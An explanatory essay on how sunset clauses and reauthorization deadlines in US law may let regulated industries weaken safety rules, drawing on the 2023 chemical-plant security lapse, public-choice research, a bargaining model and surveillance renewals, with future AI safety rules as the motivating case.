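# Recurring reauthorization cycles and industry influence over AI safety rules

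## What does it mean for a law to need renewal?

Most statutes stay in force until a legislature repeals them. Some contain a sunset clause, which ends the law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature acts. A new act that extends an expiring law, power or program, often with changes, is called a reauthorization, or renewal. The United States Congress has put expiry dates on laws about many subjects, such as surveillance, taxes and chemical plants, and lawmakers must now decide whether to do the same for safety rules on artificial intelligence (AI). A renewal date might protect the public from AI rules that the technology has made outdated, but it might also give the companies under those rules another chance, every few years, to weaken them.

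In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that it would oblige Congress to deliberate afresh, in public, at least every two years, and would give the opposition a regular occasion to warn the country. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, a history and theory of American laws that expire, takes Hamilton's argument seriously but adds that expiry dates also affect how concentrated interests lobby for favors and what legislators can extract from them in return. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on what expires, and also on the fallback, meaning the legal position if no renewal passes.

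### From expiry date to passage or lapse

As the renewal date in an existing act approaches, the congressional committee responsible for the subject drafts a bill. The bill may change only the year, or it may also reopen the rest of the statute, so companies and their critics take an interest in it long before any vote. The committee holds hearings where the agency, the regulated companies and outside groups testify, and lobbyists meet with members and their staff to press for changes to the text.

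A bill on one narrow subject has trouble getting time on the floor, so its sponsors look for another bill to attach it to. The best choice is a must-pass bill, one whose failure would do so much harm that legislators expect it to pass. A provision attached to a bill on another subject is called a rider. Sponsors often use the annual defense authorization. DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use that bill to extend the liability protections in a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, this time through 2035.

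When Congress can't renew a law on time, it often passes a short extension, usually in a stopgap funding bill, which keeps agencies open when the regular appropriations are late. Each extension sets a new deadline and restarts the bargaining. The cyber law got its latest extension from a stopgap in September 2026, which moved its expiry to December 11, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The practice is so routine that three of the four stopgaps Congress passed for fiscal year 2024 have "Other Extensions" in their titles, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*.

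A law that needs renewal lapses if the legislature does not pass an extension in time, and wide support does not guarantee passage. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes one example. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the federal security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. The companion bill in the Senate never got past introduction. On July 26 opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the House version, and the Senate then left for its recess. The program's legal authority ran out two days later.

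### Four things that can expire

A lapse means something different for each of these:

- A duty on companies. Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 for ten years and then, as Gersen notes, let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent.
- An agency's legal power. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost its power to enforce the chemical-plant rules in July 2023.
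- Funding or fee authority. The Environmental Protection Agency's authority to collect user fees (payments by regulated companies that fund the agency regulating them) under the main US chemicals law needed an extension in September 2026 and got one in a stopgap, as Bergeson reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).
- An exemption that companies want, or a preemption, which is a federal law's displacement of state law on the same matter. The liability shield in the cyber law is an exemption of this sort.

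A renewal deadline puts pressure on a safety rule's supporters when companies would be freed from a duty, and on the industry when companies would lose an exemption. The effect of expiring fees is less clear, because an agency without them has less money for enforcement but may also have less for the approvals that companies are waiting for. Actual statutes combine these kinds of provisions. The chemical-plant law contained both the plants' duties and the agency's power to enforce them, and both expired on the same day.

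### Expired money and expired power

Congress also lets many authorizations of appropriations expire, which has little effect because of how Congress spends money.

*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) describes how Congress does this in two steps. An authorization establishes an agency or program and defines what it may do. An appropriation then provides the money, usually for a year. Many authorizing laws also recommend a sum for a stated number of years, or simply "such sums as are necessary", and this recommendation is the part that expires. The requirement that Congress authorize before it appropriates comes from House and Senate rules, which date from 1837 and 1850 respectively, not from the Constitution. A House member can object to an unauthorized item in a regular funding bill, and if the chair upholds the objection, the item is removed. But the House can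 waive such objections in advance, the Senate's rule applies to fewer cases, and under House precedent the House rule does not apply to stopgap funding bills. Once Congress has passed an appropriation, the money is as legally available as any other, because the appropriation "carries its own authorization", as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, puts it.

The duties in the underlying law survive too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations*, prohibitions in an enabling statute stay in effect regardless of the agency's funding or the status of its authorization, so companies must still obey them after the authorization lapses. Enforcement can suffer, however, because an agency can keep all its obligations and still lack the money to meet them. Congress can cause that shortfall in any year's funding bill, whether or not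 the authorization has an expiry date.

Periodic renewal of this kind is mostly a postwar practice. In 1965 the director of the Bureau of the Budget told a congressional committee that about 95 percent of programs, excluding one-time projects, had long-term or indefinite authorization at the end of the Second World War. Twenty years later, almost a third of the budget depended on annual renewal. Saturno writes that committees wanted closer oversight and more influence over agencies and appropriations. Some committees later moved agencies from annual renewal to longer or irregular schedules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Changes in the Purposes and Frequency of Authorizations of Appropriations* shows for three agencies.

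The Congressional Budget Office's latest report, *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), dated August 28, counts 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. The office could tie 512 of them to 2026 appropriations, worth $494 billion, and found 308 more that were due to expire before the end of the year. In 2022 it counted 1,118 expired authorizations, with $461 billion attached, but it warns that comparisons between years show only broad trends. The age of the expired authorizations is more telling than their number, because an expiration date puts little pressure on anyone if a program can stay fully funded for ten years after it. In the 2024 edition, about half of the expired authorizations had run out at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980, and nearly two-thirds of the identified money went to activities whose authorization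 had expired more than a decade earlier.

So the $494 billion is a poor guide to how many safety rules are at risk in a renewal. It covers only explicit, time-limited authorizations of appropriations and leaves out expiring powers, duties and exemptions, the provisions whose loss would change what a company must do. Some campaigners want the funding dates to be binding too. *Congress Should Slay These Zombie Programs*, from the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, backs a bill that would phase out spending on programs with expired authorizations. If it passed, many deadlines that Congress now ignores would become binding and attract more bargaining.

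When a legal power expires, the work done under it ends, because an agency may perform only the functions that a statute gives it. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency can no longer inspect plants under the program or require them to report their chemicals or carry out their own security plans. It can only encourage them to do so. About 3,300 high-risk facilities were no longer bound by the rules, according to the notice CISA sent out on the day of the lapse, which Bulk Transporter quoted in *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. By October 2023, CISA was reporting that about 160 inspections a month were not taking place and 9,000 names a month were not being checked for terrorist ties, according to Chemical Facility Security News's *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). The gap has lasted,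 and in September 2026 GAO's *Chemical Security* recommended that the Department of Homeland Security offer plants options for voluntary vetting. According to GAO, 89 million people lived or worked near a facility with high-risk chemicals in 2025.

### Sunset clauses, review clauses and ordinary amendment

A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. Temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, as Gersen puts it, meaning in what happens when the legislature does nothing. The default matters because legislatures find it easiest to do nothing. To end a permanent law, its opponents need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A sunset clause shifts that burden to the law's supporters, who must meet it again at every expiry. When the First Congress debated an expiry date for a tax on imports, some members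 thought the date pointless because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that without the date, a president or a single chamber could block the repeal. He was worried about a bad law that nobody could get rid of, but a sunset clause also lets a single chamber end a safety rule that works by not renewing it, as the chemical-plant rules showed.

A review clause also sets a date, but for an evaluation. Someone must examine the law by then, and the law stays in force whatever the review finds. Both opponents and defenders of the law can use the findings to argue for changes, but neither can change it just by letting the deadline pass. In Britain, a 2013 act allowed ministers' regulations to include a duty of review, an expiry date, or both. Texas combines the two. Most state agencies there are abolished on a fixed date, generally twelve years after their creation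 or last renewal, unless the legislature continues them. Before that date, a commission reviews each agency and holds public hearings.

Congress can amend any statute, permanent or temporary, whenever it has the votes, and a rider on a must-pass bill can weaken either kind. A law without a sunset clause is still open to industry pressure. A sunset clause adds a known date on which the law will lapse unless Congress renews it.

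In practice the two kinds of renewal overlap. A bill needed only to renew a funding authorization can also rewrite permanent safety duties, because it is the bill on that subject that everyone expects to advance. Lobbyists still get a regular chance to seek changes, but the duties stay in force if the bill fails, so supporters of the duties can reject a bad deal without losing them. They cannot do that when the duties themselves are about to expire.

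### What counts as weakening

A renewal weakens a safety rule if, compared with the law in force just before it, the new law covers fewer companies, products or activities, delays a deadline, requires less of the companies it covers, or makes enforcement harder by giving the agency narrower powers, smaller penalties or less money. A lapse is the extreme case. A renewal would weaken an AI law, for example, if it raised the revenue threshold above which the law covers developers, or let developers assess their own models where the old law required an outside auditor. Widening an exemption also weakens the rule. Extending an exemption unchanged does not, although it leaves the rule weaker than if the exemption had expired.

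A weaker rule may be a better one if the part Congress dropped was expensive and protected nobody. Industry also may not have asked for the change. The chemical-plant rules expired even though the Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates, a trade association of specialty chemical makers, had urged senators to pass the extension quickly. Its members had worked with the program for years.

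## Why might repeated renewal favour industry?

The case that renewals favor industry draws on sixty years of work in economics and law, mostly on price regulation and tax breaks. If a safety rule costs ten companies millions of dollars each and makes each member of the public slightly safer, the companies have good reason to read every line of a renewal bill, but hardly anyone else does.

The economist Mancur Olson explained the difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a large group benefit from whatever the group wins whether or not they helped, so most leave the work to others. Organizing also costs more as a group grows. Viswanathan (2007) uses this point of Olson's in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* to explain who lobbies on expiring tax laws. Ten companies can cover those costs more easily than ten million people can. The imbalance exists under permanent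 laws too, but frequent renewals may make it worse, because a trade association keeps its lawyers and lobbyists on staff between renewals, while public interest in a subject comes and goes.

### What industries want from a law

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. His best-known examples were state weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that both came mostly from legislatures, not agencies. His theory therefore covers the bodies that renew statutes. In Sam Peltzman's more general version of 1976, politicians compare the support they gain from an industry with the support they lose among everyone else, and they usually stop short of giving the industry all it wants. On this view, a large company may welcome a safety rule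 that its smaller rivals can't afford, and at a renewal it may ask for a change in who bears the cost.

A law's value to an interest group also depends on how long it lasts. In 1975 William Landes and Richard Posner described statutes as deals between legislators and interest groups, and argued that a group will offer legislators more for a deal that later legislatures can't easily undo. By the same reasoning, a company should want permanent exemptions and temporary duties. A sunset clause on a safety duty therefore takes away part of what the duty's supporters won, even before anyone proposes changing the text.

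The expected end date may also change how companies behave before it arrives. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011), the fullest case against temporary laws, repeats an argument that a company may do little to comply with a temporary environmental rule if compliance is expensive and renewal looks unlikely. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton dust standards once they had paid to comply, presumably because the expense now kept newcomers out. If Viscusi is right, paying to comply with a lasting rule can give companies a reason to defend it, and a company that puts off compliance until the expiry date would have no such reason to support renewal. Carpenter and Moss aren't convinced, since inertia or broad public support could also explain the firms' silence.

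### What a deadline is worth to a legislator

Legislators can profit from an expiry date too. Fred McChesney, an economist and law professor, studied what he called rent extraction, in which legislators obtain money or support by threatening a costly law or the loss of a valued one. Kysar argues that a sunset clause strengthens the threat, since Congress can end an expiring tax break by doing nothing. Renewing a law also takes more of Congress's time than leaving a permanent one alone, so the beneficiaries have to offer more to get a renewal, and must do so again at the next expiry date.

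The standard example is the US tax credit for research. Viswanathan put its value at more than $2 billion and noted that only a few large corporations could use it. Members of the tax-writing committees solicited contributions from these companies and their lobbyists, and experts paid by the companies helped write the technical details. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who said that with temporary tax provisions "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage", and a member of Congress who, when an aide asked why these provisions weren't permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" After nearly three decades of renewals, President Obama proposed making the research credit permanent. According to Kysar, Senate Republicans responded with a letter asking for it to be extended and improved instead.

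The quotations are good evidence of motive but poor evidence of how much additional money the expiry dates brought in. Viswanathan concedes that companies might spend about as much on occasional permanent changes as on frequent renewals. The article gives two reasons to expect more spending with sunsets. Companies discount long-term promises from politicians who may lose office or influence, so they will pay more for favors that arrive soon. Campaign finance law also limits what a politician can accept in a year, which makes a series of smaller payments more attractive than one large one.

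George Yin, a law professor who favors some temporary laws, objects that legislators can also threaten permanent laws repeatedly, and that they always have other bills to sell. Kysar replies to the first point that repealing a law takes more effort than letting one expire, which seems right. On the second, Kysar doubts that demand is unlimited, because only a few groups can pay any one legislator a great deal. Kysar supports this with a count of donations in 2008, when the median senator received five from political action committees giving $5,000 or more. This evidence is thin, since large donations are only one of the things a group can offer.

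The timing of expiring tax provisions also offers some evidence. Kysar (2019) reports in *Dynamic Legislation* that the tax code had 44 such provisions before the McCain–Feingold law tightened campaign finance in 2002 and more than 200 afterwards, as one would expect if legislators were using expiry dates to spread contributions over time. But the big tax cuts of 2001 to 2003 fall in the same period, and Viswanathan attributes their expiry dates mainly to budget rules that made temporary cuts look cheaper. Those rules could have produced much of the increase without any change in fundraising.

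Almost all of this literature is about benefits that companies want to keep, so it is of limited use here. When a safety duty is about to expire, the companies it binds don't need to pay anyone to let it lapse. Its supporters need Congress to act, and they usually have less to offer. The closest parallel in Viswanathan's article is a temporary tax increase, which gains few defenders while it is in force and so is likely to end "with a whimper rather than a bang". A safety duty should fare somewhat better, since some of its beneficiaries, such as unions or the families of accident victims, do organize. Legislators may still use the duty's expiry to raise money because, as Kysar notes, an approaching date lets them hold out hope to both sides.

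Some reformers expected expiry dates to have the opposite effect. In 1969 the political theorist Theodore Lowi, who thought that federal agencies served lobbyists, proposed a limit of five to ten years on the laws that created them. He hoped that the pressure of legislative review would weaken interest groups. Gersen defends temporary laws partly by arguing that lobbyists who must keep coming back have a reason to be truthful. Kysar replies that the same repeated contact can lead a legislator to act for an interest group regardless of the information it provides. Both effects are plausible and could occur in the same committee, with lobbyists giving accurate facts but only about the matters they choose to raise.

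The fate of the proposed Sunset Act of 1977, one of the bills that Lowi's idea inspired, supports the pessimists. The bill would have put all federal programs on a five-year renewal cycle. Kysar writes that interest groups successfully lobbied to remove tax breaks from the review, over the protests of a group of senators. If organized groups can help decide which laws expire, they can try to keep expiry dates off the provisions they value and leave them on the rest.

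### A bargaining example

A renewal can weaken a rule even if no money changes hands, because an expiry date changes what each side gets if the talks fail. The basic model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In it, an official called the agenda setter makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a majority votes no, everyone gets the fallback outcome.

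One of their illustrations is a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on a new bridge. Voters will reject an expensive replacement if they already have a good bridge, but if theirs is terrible, they will approve almost any proposal. They will do so even at a price they would all like reduced, because nobody has proposed a cheaper bridge for them to vote on. The worse the fallback is for the people who must approve an offer, the more the person making the offer can get.

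The same reasoning works for a safety rule. Strictness can be scored from 0, meaning no rule, to 10. In this illustration, the safety side's ideal is 7 and the industry side's is 2. Industry's ideal is above 0 because companies often want some common rule, as the specialty chemical makers did when they asked senators to save the chemical-plant program. One side writes the bill, and both must consent to it. Each side accepts an offer *x* if it is no farther from that side's ideal *a* than the fallback *q* is, that is, when |*x* − *a*| ≤ |*q* − *a*|.

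The first case is a permanent rule set at 7. If the talks fail, the rule stays in place. The safety side wants exactly 7, so it rejects every other offer, and the rule stays at 7 no matter who writes the bill.

If the same rule has an expiry date and a fallback of 0, a lapse would leave the industry side 2 points from its ideal, so it would accept anything from 0 to 4. The safety side would be 7 points from its ideal, so it would accept any offer on the scale. If the safety side writes the renewal, it proposes 4, the strictest rule the industry side will accept. If the industry side writes it, it proposes 2, and the safety side accepts. The expiry date leaves the safety side 3 points worse off in the first case and 5 in the second, although neither side's preferences have changed.

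The result reverses when the expiring provision is an exemption. Suppose an exemption holds strictness at 2, and the rule would return to 8 without it. At 8, the industry side would be 6 points from its ideal, so it would accept anything up to 8. The safety side would be only 1 point from its ideal, so it would accept nothing below 6. Renewal yields 7 if the safety side writes the bill and 6 if the industry side does. If the exemption had been permanent, the industry side would have refused every change and kept strictness at 2.

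| Provision | Fallback | Safety side accepts | Industry side accepts | Result if safety side writes | Result if industry side writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule at 7 | 7 | 7 only | 0 to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Rule at 7 that expires | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Permanent exemption at 2 | 2 | 2 to 10 | 2 only | 2 | 2 |
| Exemption at 2 that expires | 8 | 6 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 7 | 6 |

In this example, the fallback, meaning what applies if the law lapses, matters more than the expiry itself. The side that can better tolerate a lapse has the advantage, and that advantage grows if it also writes the bill. The fallback is therefore a design decision for anyone drafting an expiring law.

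A 1976 Senate bill would have required Congress to reauthorize federal programs at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal doubted that such sunset laws would cut spending as their sponsors hoped. They suggested that if Congress was unwilling to let a program's funding fall to zero, an agency that wanted to do more and controlled the proposal could use that threat to obtain a larger budget. A safety regulator could gain in the same way, but only if the legislators who must approve its bill consider a lapse worse than the bill.

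School finance in Oregon provided a real-world test of the model. Before 1987, when voters rejected a school district's proposed budget, spending fell back to a level that was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept the fallback at or above the previous year's dollar amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared the two periods in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is good evidence that fallbacks affect bargains, but it comes from local referendums, where voters can't amend the proposal the way members of Congress often can.

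### Why a rule need not keep getting weaker

Suppose the expiring rule comes up for a second renewal, both sides want what they wanted before, and the safety side writes the bill again. The rule now stands at 4 but the fallback is still 0, so the industry side still accepts anything up to 4. The second renewal therefore yields 4, and so would the tenth. In this example, the rule drops once, at the first renewal, and does not decline after that. Explaining how repeated renewals could gradually weaken a rule requires an additional cause.

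Preferences might shift between renewals. If the fallback is 0 and the safety side writes the bill, the result is twice the industry's ideal, up to the safety side's ideal of 7. If the industry's ideal drops from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1, perhaps because new competitors make compliance more burdensome, successive renewals yield 4, 3 and 2. Preferences can also move the other way, and an industry that came to want a 3 would accept a 6. A permanent rule can also weaken. If its supporters lose conviction and their ideal falls from 7 to 5, they will accept an industry bill that sets the rule at 3.

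A change in who writes the bill has a simpler effect. If the industry side takes over the drafting after an election or a change of committee chair, the result drops from 4 to 2, then returns to 4 when the safety side regains control. Over many renewals, the result swings more than it declines, unless the industry side keeps control permanently.

Public attention probably matters most. The example assumes that the rule starts at 7, although the industry side would accept no more than 4, and public attention can explain how it got there. Legislatures often pass safety laws after disasters, when companies have more to fear from having no law, since angry customers, lawsuits or tougher state rules may follow. Suppose these fears make a lapse 3 points worse for the industry side than its distance from 0 alone would suggest. It will then accept anything within 5 points of its ideal, including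 a 7. If this extra harm falls to 2 points by the first renewal, 1 by the second and 0 by the third, the renewals yield 6, 5 and 4. This is a steady decline, although it stops at 4. A permanent rule passed at the same moment would have stayed at 7, because its supporters would not have had to win the argument again after the public lost interest. People who think legislatures overreact to disasters will see this decline as an argument for sunset clauses.

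Riders work differently because they bring in matters unrelated to the rule. Suppose the industry side attaches a weakening provision to a must-pass funding bill, and the rest of the bill is worth 2 points to the safety side. The safety side will then accept a loss of up to 2 points, even on a permanent rule, and the rule falls from 7 to 5. That 5 becomes the new fallback, so the same maneuver on the next funding bill lowers the rule to 3, and a third lowers it to 2, where the industry side stops. In this model, riders can therefore weaken a permanent rule step by step. The safety side can raise a rule in the same way if the industry needs the funding bill.

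Renewal dates create a regular supply of bills that somebody badly needs to pass. Kysar gives an example from taxation. Until the 1980s, income tax brackets didn't adjust for inflation, so rising prices pushed people into higher brackets and Congress had to cut taxes from time to time. It also used those bills to reward particular interests. In 1981 Congress passed automatic adjustments, which removed the need for the bills and the regular opportunity to give such rewards.

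Romer and Rosenthal modeled a single vote. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models bargaining that goes on indefinitely. In every period, two parties divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. They spend more on the public good when that spending continues until somebody changes it than when they must agree on it afresh each time. Under some conditions, such as when the parties are patient and power changes hands often, both can expect to do better with the lasting program. The result supports the idea that a public benefit is safer when it is the default, although the model is about budgets rather than safety rules and neither party represents an industry.

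### What would prove capture

People who see a rule weakened at a renewal often call it regulatory capture, meaning that the regulated industry's efforts have steered regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Carpenter and Moss think observers make this charge far too easily, and they require three things of anyone who makes it. The person must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the change and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

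Much of the familiar evidence falls short of this. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission enforcing the act would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture, but it proves only that one interested observer expected it. Evidence that an industry had a motive is a reason to investigate whether capture occurred, but isn't enough to prove it.

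Showing that companies came out ahead is also not enough to prove capture. Stigler wanted researchers to infer the purpose of a law from its winners and losers. The economist Roger Noll answered that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter notes that generations of research have shown only a partial association between policy outcomes and the factors scholars suspected of influencing them. Carpenter and Moss consider the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which limited entry into the US airline business, the nearest thing to a proven American case, but even there no firm proof exists that the airlines' efforts caused the policy.

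For a renewal, the second part of the standard is often the easiest to meet, because anyone can compare the old text with the new one, but causation is harder to show. In the bargaining example, the rule fell from 7 to 4 even though the safety side wrote the bill, and someone who saw only the two texts could easily have blamed the lobbyists. Better evidence would be a company's draft that reappears in the statute, or votes that changed after a lobbying campaign and can't be explained by an election or a new accident record. A list of meetings and donations shows that an industry had access and a motive. That makes capture plausible and worth investigating, but it doesn't show how much the industry changed the rule.

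The hardest part of identifying capture is measuring the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested that a practical measure is the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency ignores its own statute, but a renewal rewrites the statute and so changes the measure. Using the earlier statute instead assumes that the earlier Congress was right, when a weaker renewed rule might be better. Carpenter and Moss add that deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, since voters can reward or punish the legislators for it.

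The standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead researchers to miss some real cases. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry's influence makes regulation worse than it could be, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. If that is right, evidence that companies weakened a safety rule at a renewal is usually a reason to repair the rule rather than let it lapse.

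## What is gained by revising a law on a schedule?

Fixing a law requires passing another one, and legislatures seldom return to a subject unless something pushes them to. A statute on a fast-moving technology can therefore stay in force long after the facts behind it have changed. People who favor expiry dates want a deadline that makes lawmakers review the law, and they think this is worth the risk of having to bargain over it again.

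### Writing laws before the facts are in

One of Gersen's arguments for temporary laws is that legislators responding to a new danger have to act when they know least about it. An expiry date gives them a fixed occasion to put what they have learned since into the law. In Gersen's view, temporary laws work better than permanent ones when early judgments are probably inaccurate, and worse when they are probably right. Newly recognized risks are the best candidates for temporary laws, because the facts are uncertain and fear can distort judgment. Gersen's case study is terrorism policy after September 11, 2001, but AI fits the description at least as well. James Madison predicted at the Constitutional Convention that in doubtful cases legislatures would limit how long laws lasted, so that a law would need renewal instead of repeal.

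Gersen concedes that passing a temporary law again and again probably takes more work than passing a permanent one once. But supporters of a permanent law, Gersen argues, must also defend it every year against attempts to repeal or amend it. A law that ends in three years attracts fewer of these attempts, because opponents do better to save their effort for the renewal, when blocking is easier. A safety rule would benefit from facing fewer challenges between renewals, but its defenders would then have to win on a date for which their opponents have had years to prepare.

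Expiry also strengthens Congress against the executive branch, as Gerry's point about blocked repeals implied. A president who wants to keep a temporary power must ask Congress to renew it, and Congress can demand changes in return. Gersen doubts part of Hamilton's argument, though, because a later Congress may well repeal a policy that is plainly against the public interest even without a deadline. Lawmakers may also examine a law less closely at renewal than they did the first time, and renewals can indeed become routine.

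Thirty-six states adopted scheduled review of their agencies between 1976 and 1982, according to research cited in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres 2022). By 1990, a survey had found that twelve states had given it up. Their reasons included the cost of the reviews, low public participation, intensive lobbying, and the reviews' failure to end as many agencies as legislators had hoped. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's verdict that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. Sunsets therefore have a poor record as a way of getting rid of agencies, but that record is weaker evidence about whether a deadline improves the laws that survive.

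### Old powers and new problems

*Delegation and Time* (Adler and Walker, 2020) starts from a different problem. Congress gives an agency broad power and then leaves the statute alone. When problems arise that the original Congress never considered, the agency has to stretch its old mandate to deal with them, and it may end up doing things that no current majority in Congress would vote for.

Most of the American debate over delegation is about how much power Congress hands over, not how long ago it did so. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but Adler and Walker count only two laws, perhaps three, that the Supreme Court has struck down on this ground, all in the 1930s. Congress itself can cancel a major new agency rule under the Congressional Review Act by simple majorities and with the president's approval, as it did with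 14 rules from the end of the Obama administration. It can also attach riders to funding bills. Both methods are better at stopping an agency than at giving it new instructions, and they leave the old statute unchanged.

Adler and Walker want Congress to return to regularly reauthorizing the statutes that govern regulation. At each renewal, Congress would review what the agency had done and correct the mandate where the agency's actions no longer matched it. In their view, only some statutes would need an expiry date or a "hammer", a default that takes effect if Congress fails to act and is meant to be unwelcome enough to make it act. They accept that in other fields Congress may decide the drawbacks of compulsory renewal outweigh its benefits.

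The diagnosis is persuasive, but a Congress that can't agree to update a law may not agree to renew it either, as happened with the chemical-plant rules. Adler and Walker also observe that Congress tends to legislate in bursts after emergencies and to delegate broadly before it has worked out a suitable response. A scheduled renewal would probably fall at a calmer time, which should make for more careful drafting. But the public also pays less attention at calmer times, which tends to hurt a safety rule's supporters.

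### Does an expiry date help a law pass?

Sponsors often add a sunset clause to win votes. Opponents may expect a law that ends soon to do less harm and to give them a second chance to defeat it. In Gersen's arithmetic, a law that brings a benefit *v* every year, forever, is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the weight people give to next year's benefit compared with this year's. If the law ends after *n* years and nobody renews it, it is worth *v*(1 − *δⁿ*)/(1 − *δ*). With *δ* at 0.9, a five-year law is worth about 41 percent as much as a permanent one. The harm that opponents expect falls by the same proportion, so a sunset clause weakens both opposition and support, and it might not gain votes overall.

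Bills with sunset provisions passed more often in one study, but the provisions may not be the reason. Underhill and Ayres describe the study, by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel, of 1,025 randomly selected bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Thirteen percent of the bills with sunset provisions became law, compared with 5 percent of the others. The gap could have other causes, since many bills that Congress has to pass anyway, such as funding bills, have expiration dates. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passage by about 60 percent on average, but their model assumes that temporary laws are easier to enact. Their result also doesn't show whose votes changed.

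Law professors Underhill and Ayres studied this question in a randomized experiment. In the fall of 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about one proposed federal law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. The proposal was liberal, conservative or neutral. On overdoses, for example, the liberal law would allow people to use drugs in designated places with medical help available, and the conservative law would raise the penalties for possession.

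The researchers also varied the ending. Some participants read nothing about expiry. Others read that the law would end in five years unless Congress renewed it, and the rest that it would end in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Everyone then rated their support on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were:

| Who rated which law | No expiry | Ends unless Congress renews | Ends unless certified effective |
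|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal law | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative law | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Across the whole sample, neither kind of sunset made a significant difference. Liberals rated conservative laws more favorably, by 0.55 points with an ordinary sunset and 0.63 with the conditional one, or roughly three-tenths of a standard deviation. Their average stayed below the midpoint of 4, so they were less opposed but still not supportive. Conservatives didn't become any more favorable to liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side compromises and the other doesn't reciprocate.

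The difference between the two sides may not be reliable. Only about 60 conservatives rated each version of the liberal laws, and Underhill and Ayres warn that they designed the sample to test overall effects, not subgroups. They did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. The participants were online volunteers, not members of Congress, who bargain over votes and have experience with renewals. Still, the experiment does not support the general claim that sunsets make laws easier to pass. Sponsors of an AI safety duty that conservatives regard as a liberal proposal could give up its permanence without gaining any support.

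### The phone-records power

An expiry date sometimes helps to bring about reform. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the September 11 attacks, put expiry dates on several surveillance powers. Congress renewed most of them in March 2006. The National Security Agency used one of these powers, Section 215, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, as the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Congress missed the 2015 deadline to renew Section 215, and the power lapsed. Within days Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which restored the expired powers but ended the bulk collection.

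Underhill and Ayres mention this episode as a sign that sunsets can be ineffective, since Congress reversed the lapse so quickly. But the law Congress passed was narrower than the one that had expired. The deadline was only part of the reason, because Snowden's disclosures had turned many people against the program and a federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorize it. The deadline contributed because the intelligence agencies would have lost other powers too without a new law, which gave their allies in Congress a reason to accept limits.

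The later history of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, is less clear-cut. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, describes how revelations that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had misused the power led to calls to end it. In December 2023 Congress extended it to April 2024 through the annual defense authorization. Early in the morning after it expired, Congress renewed it for two years, until April 2026.

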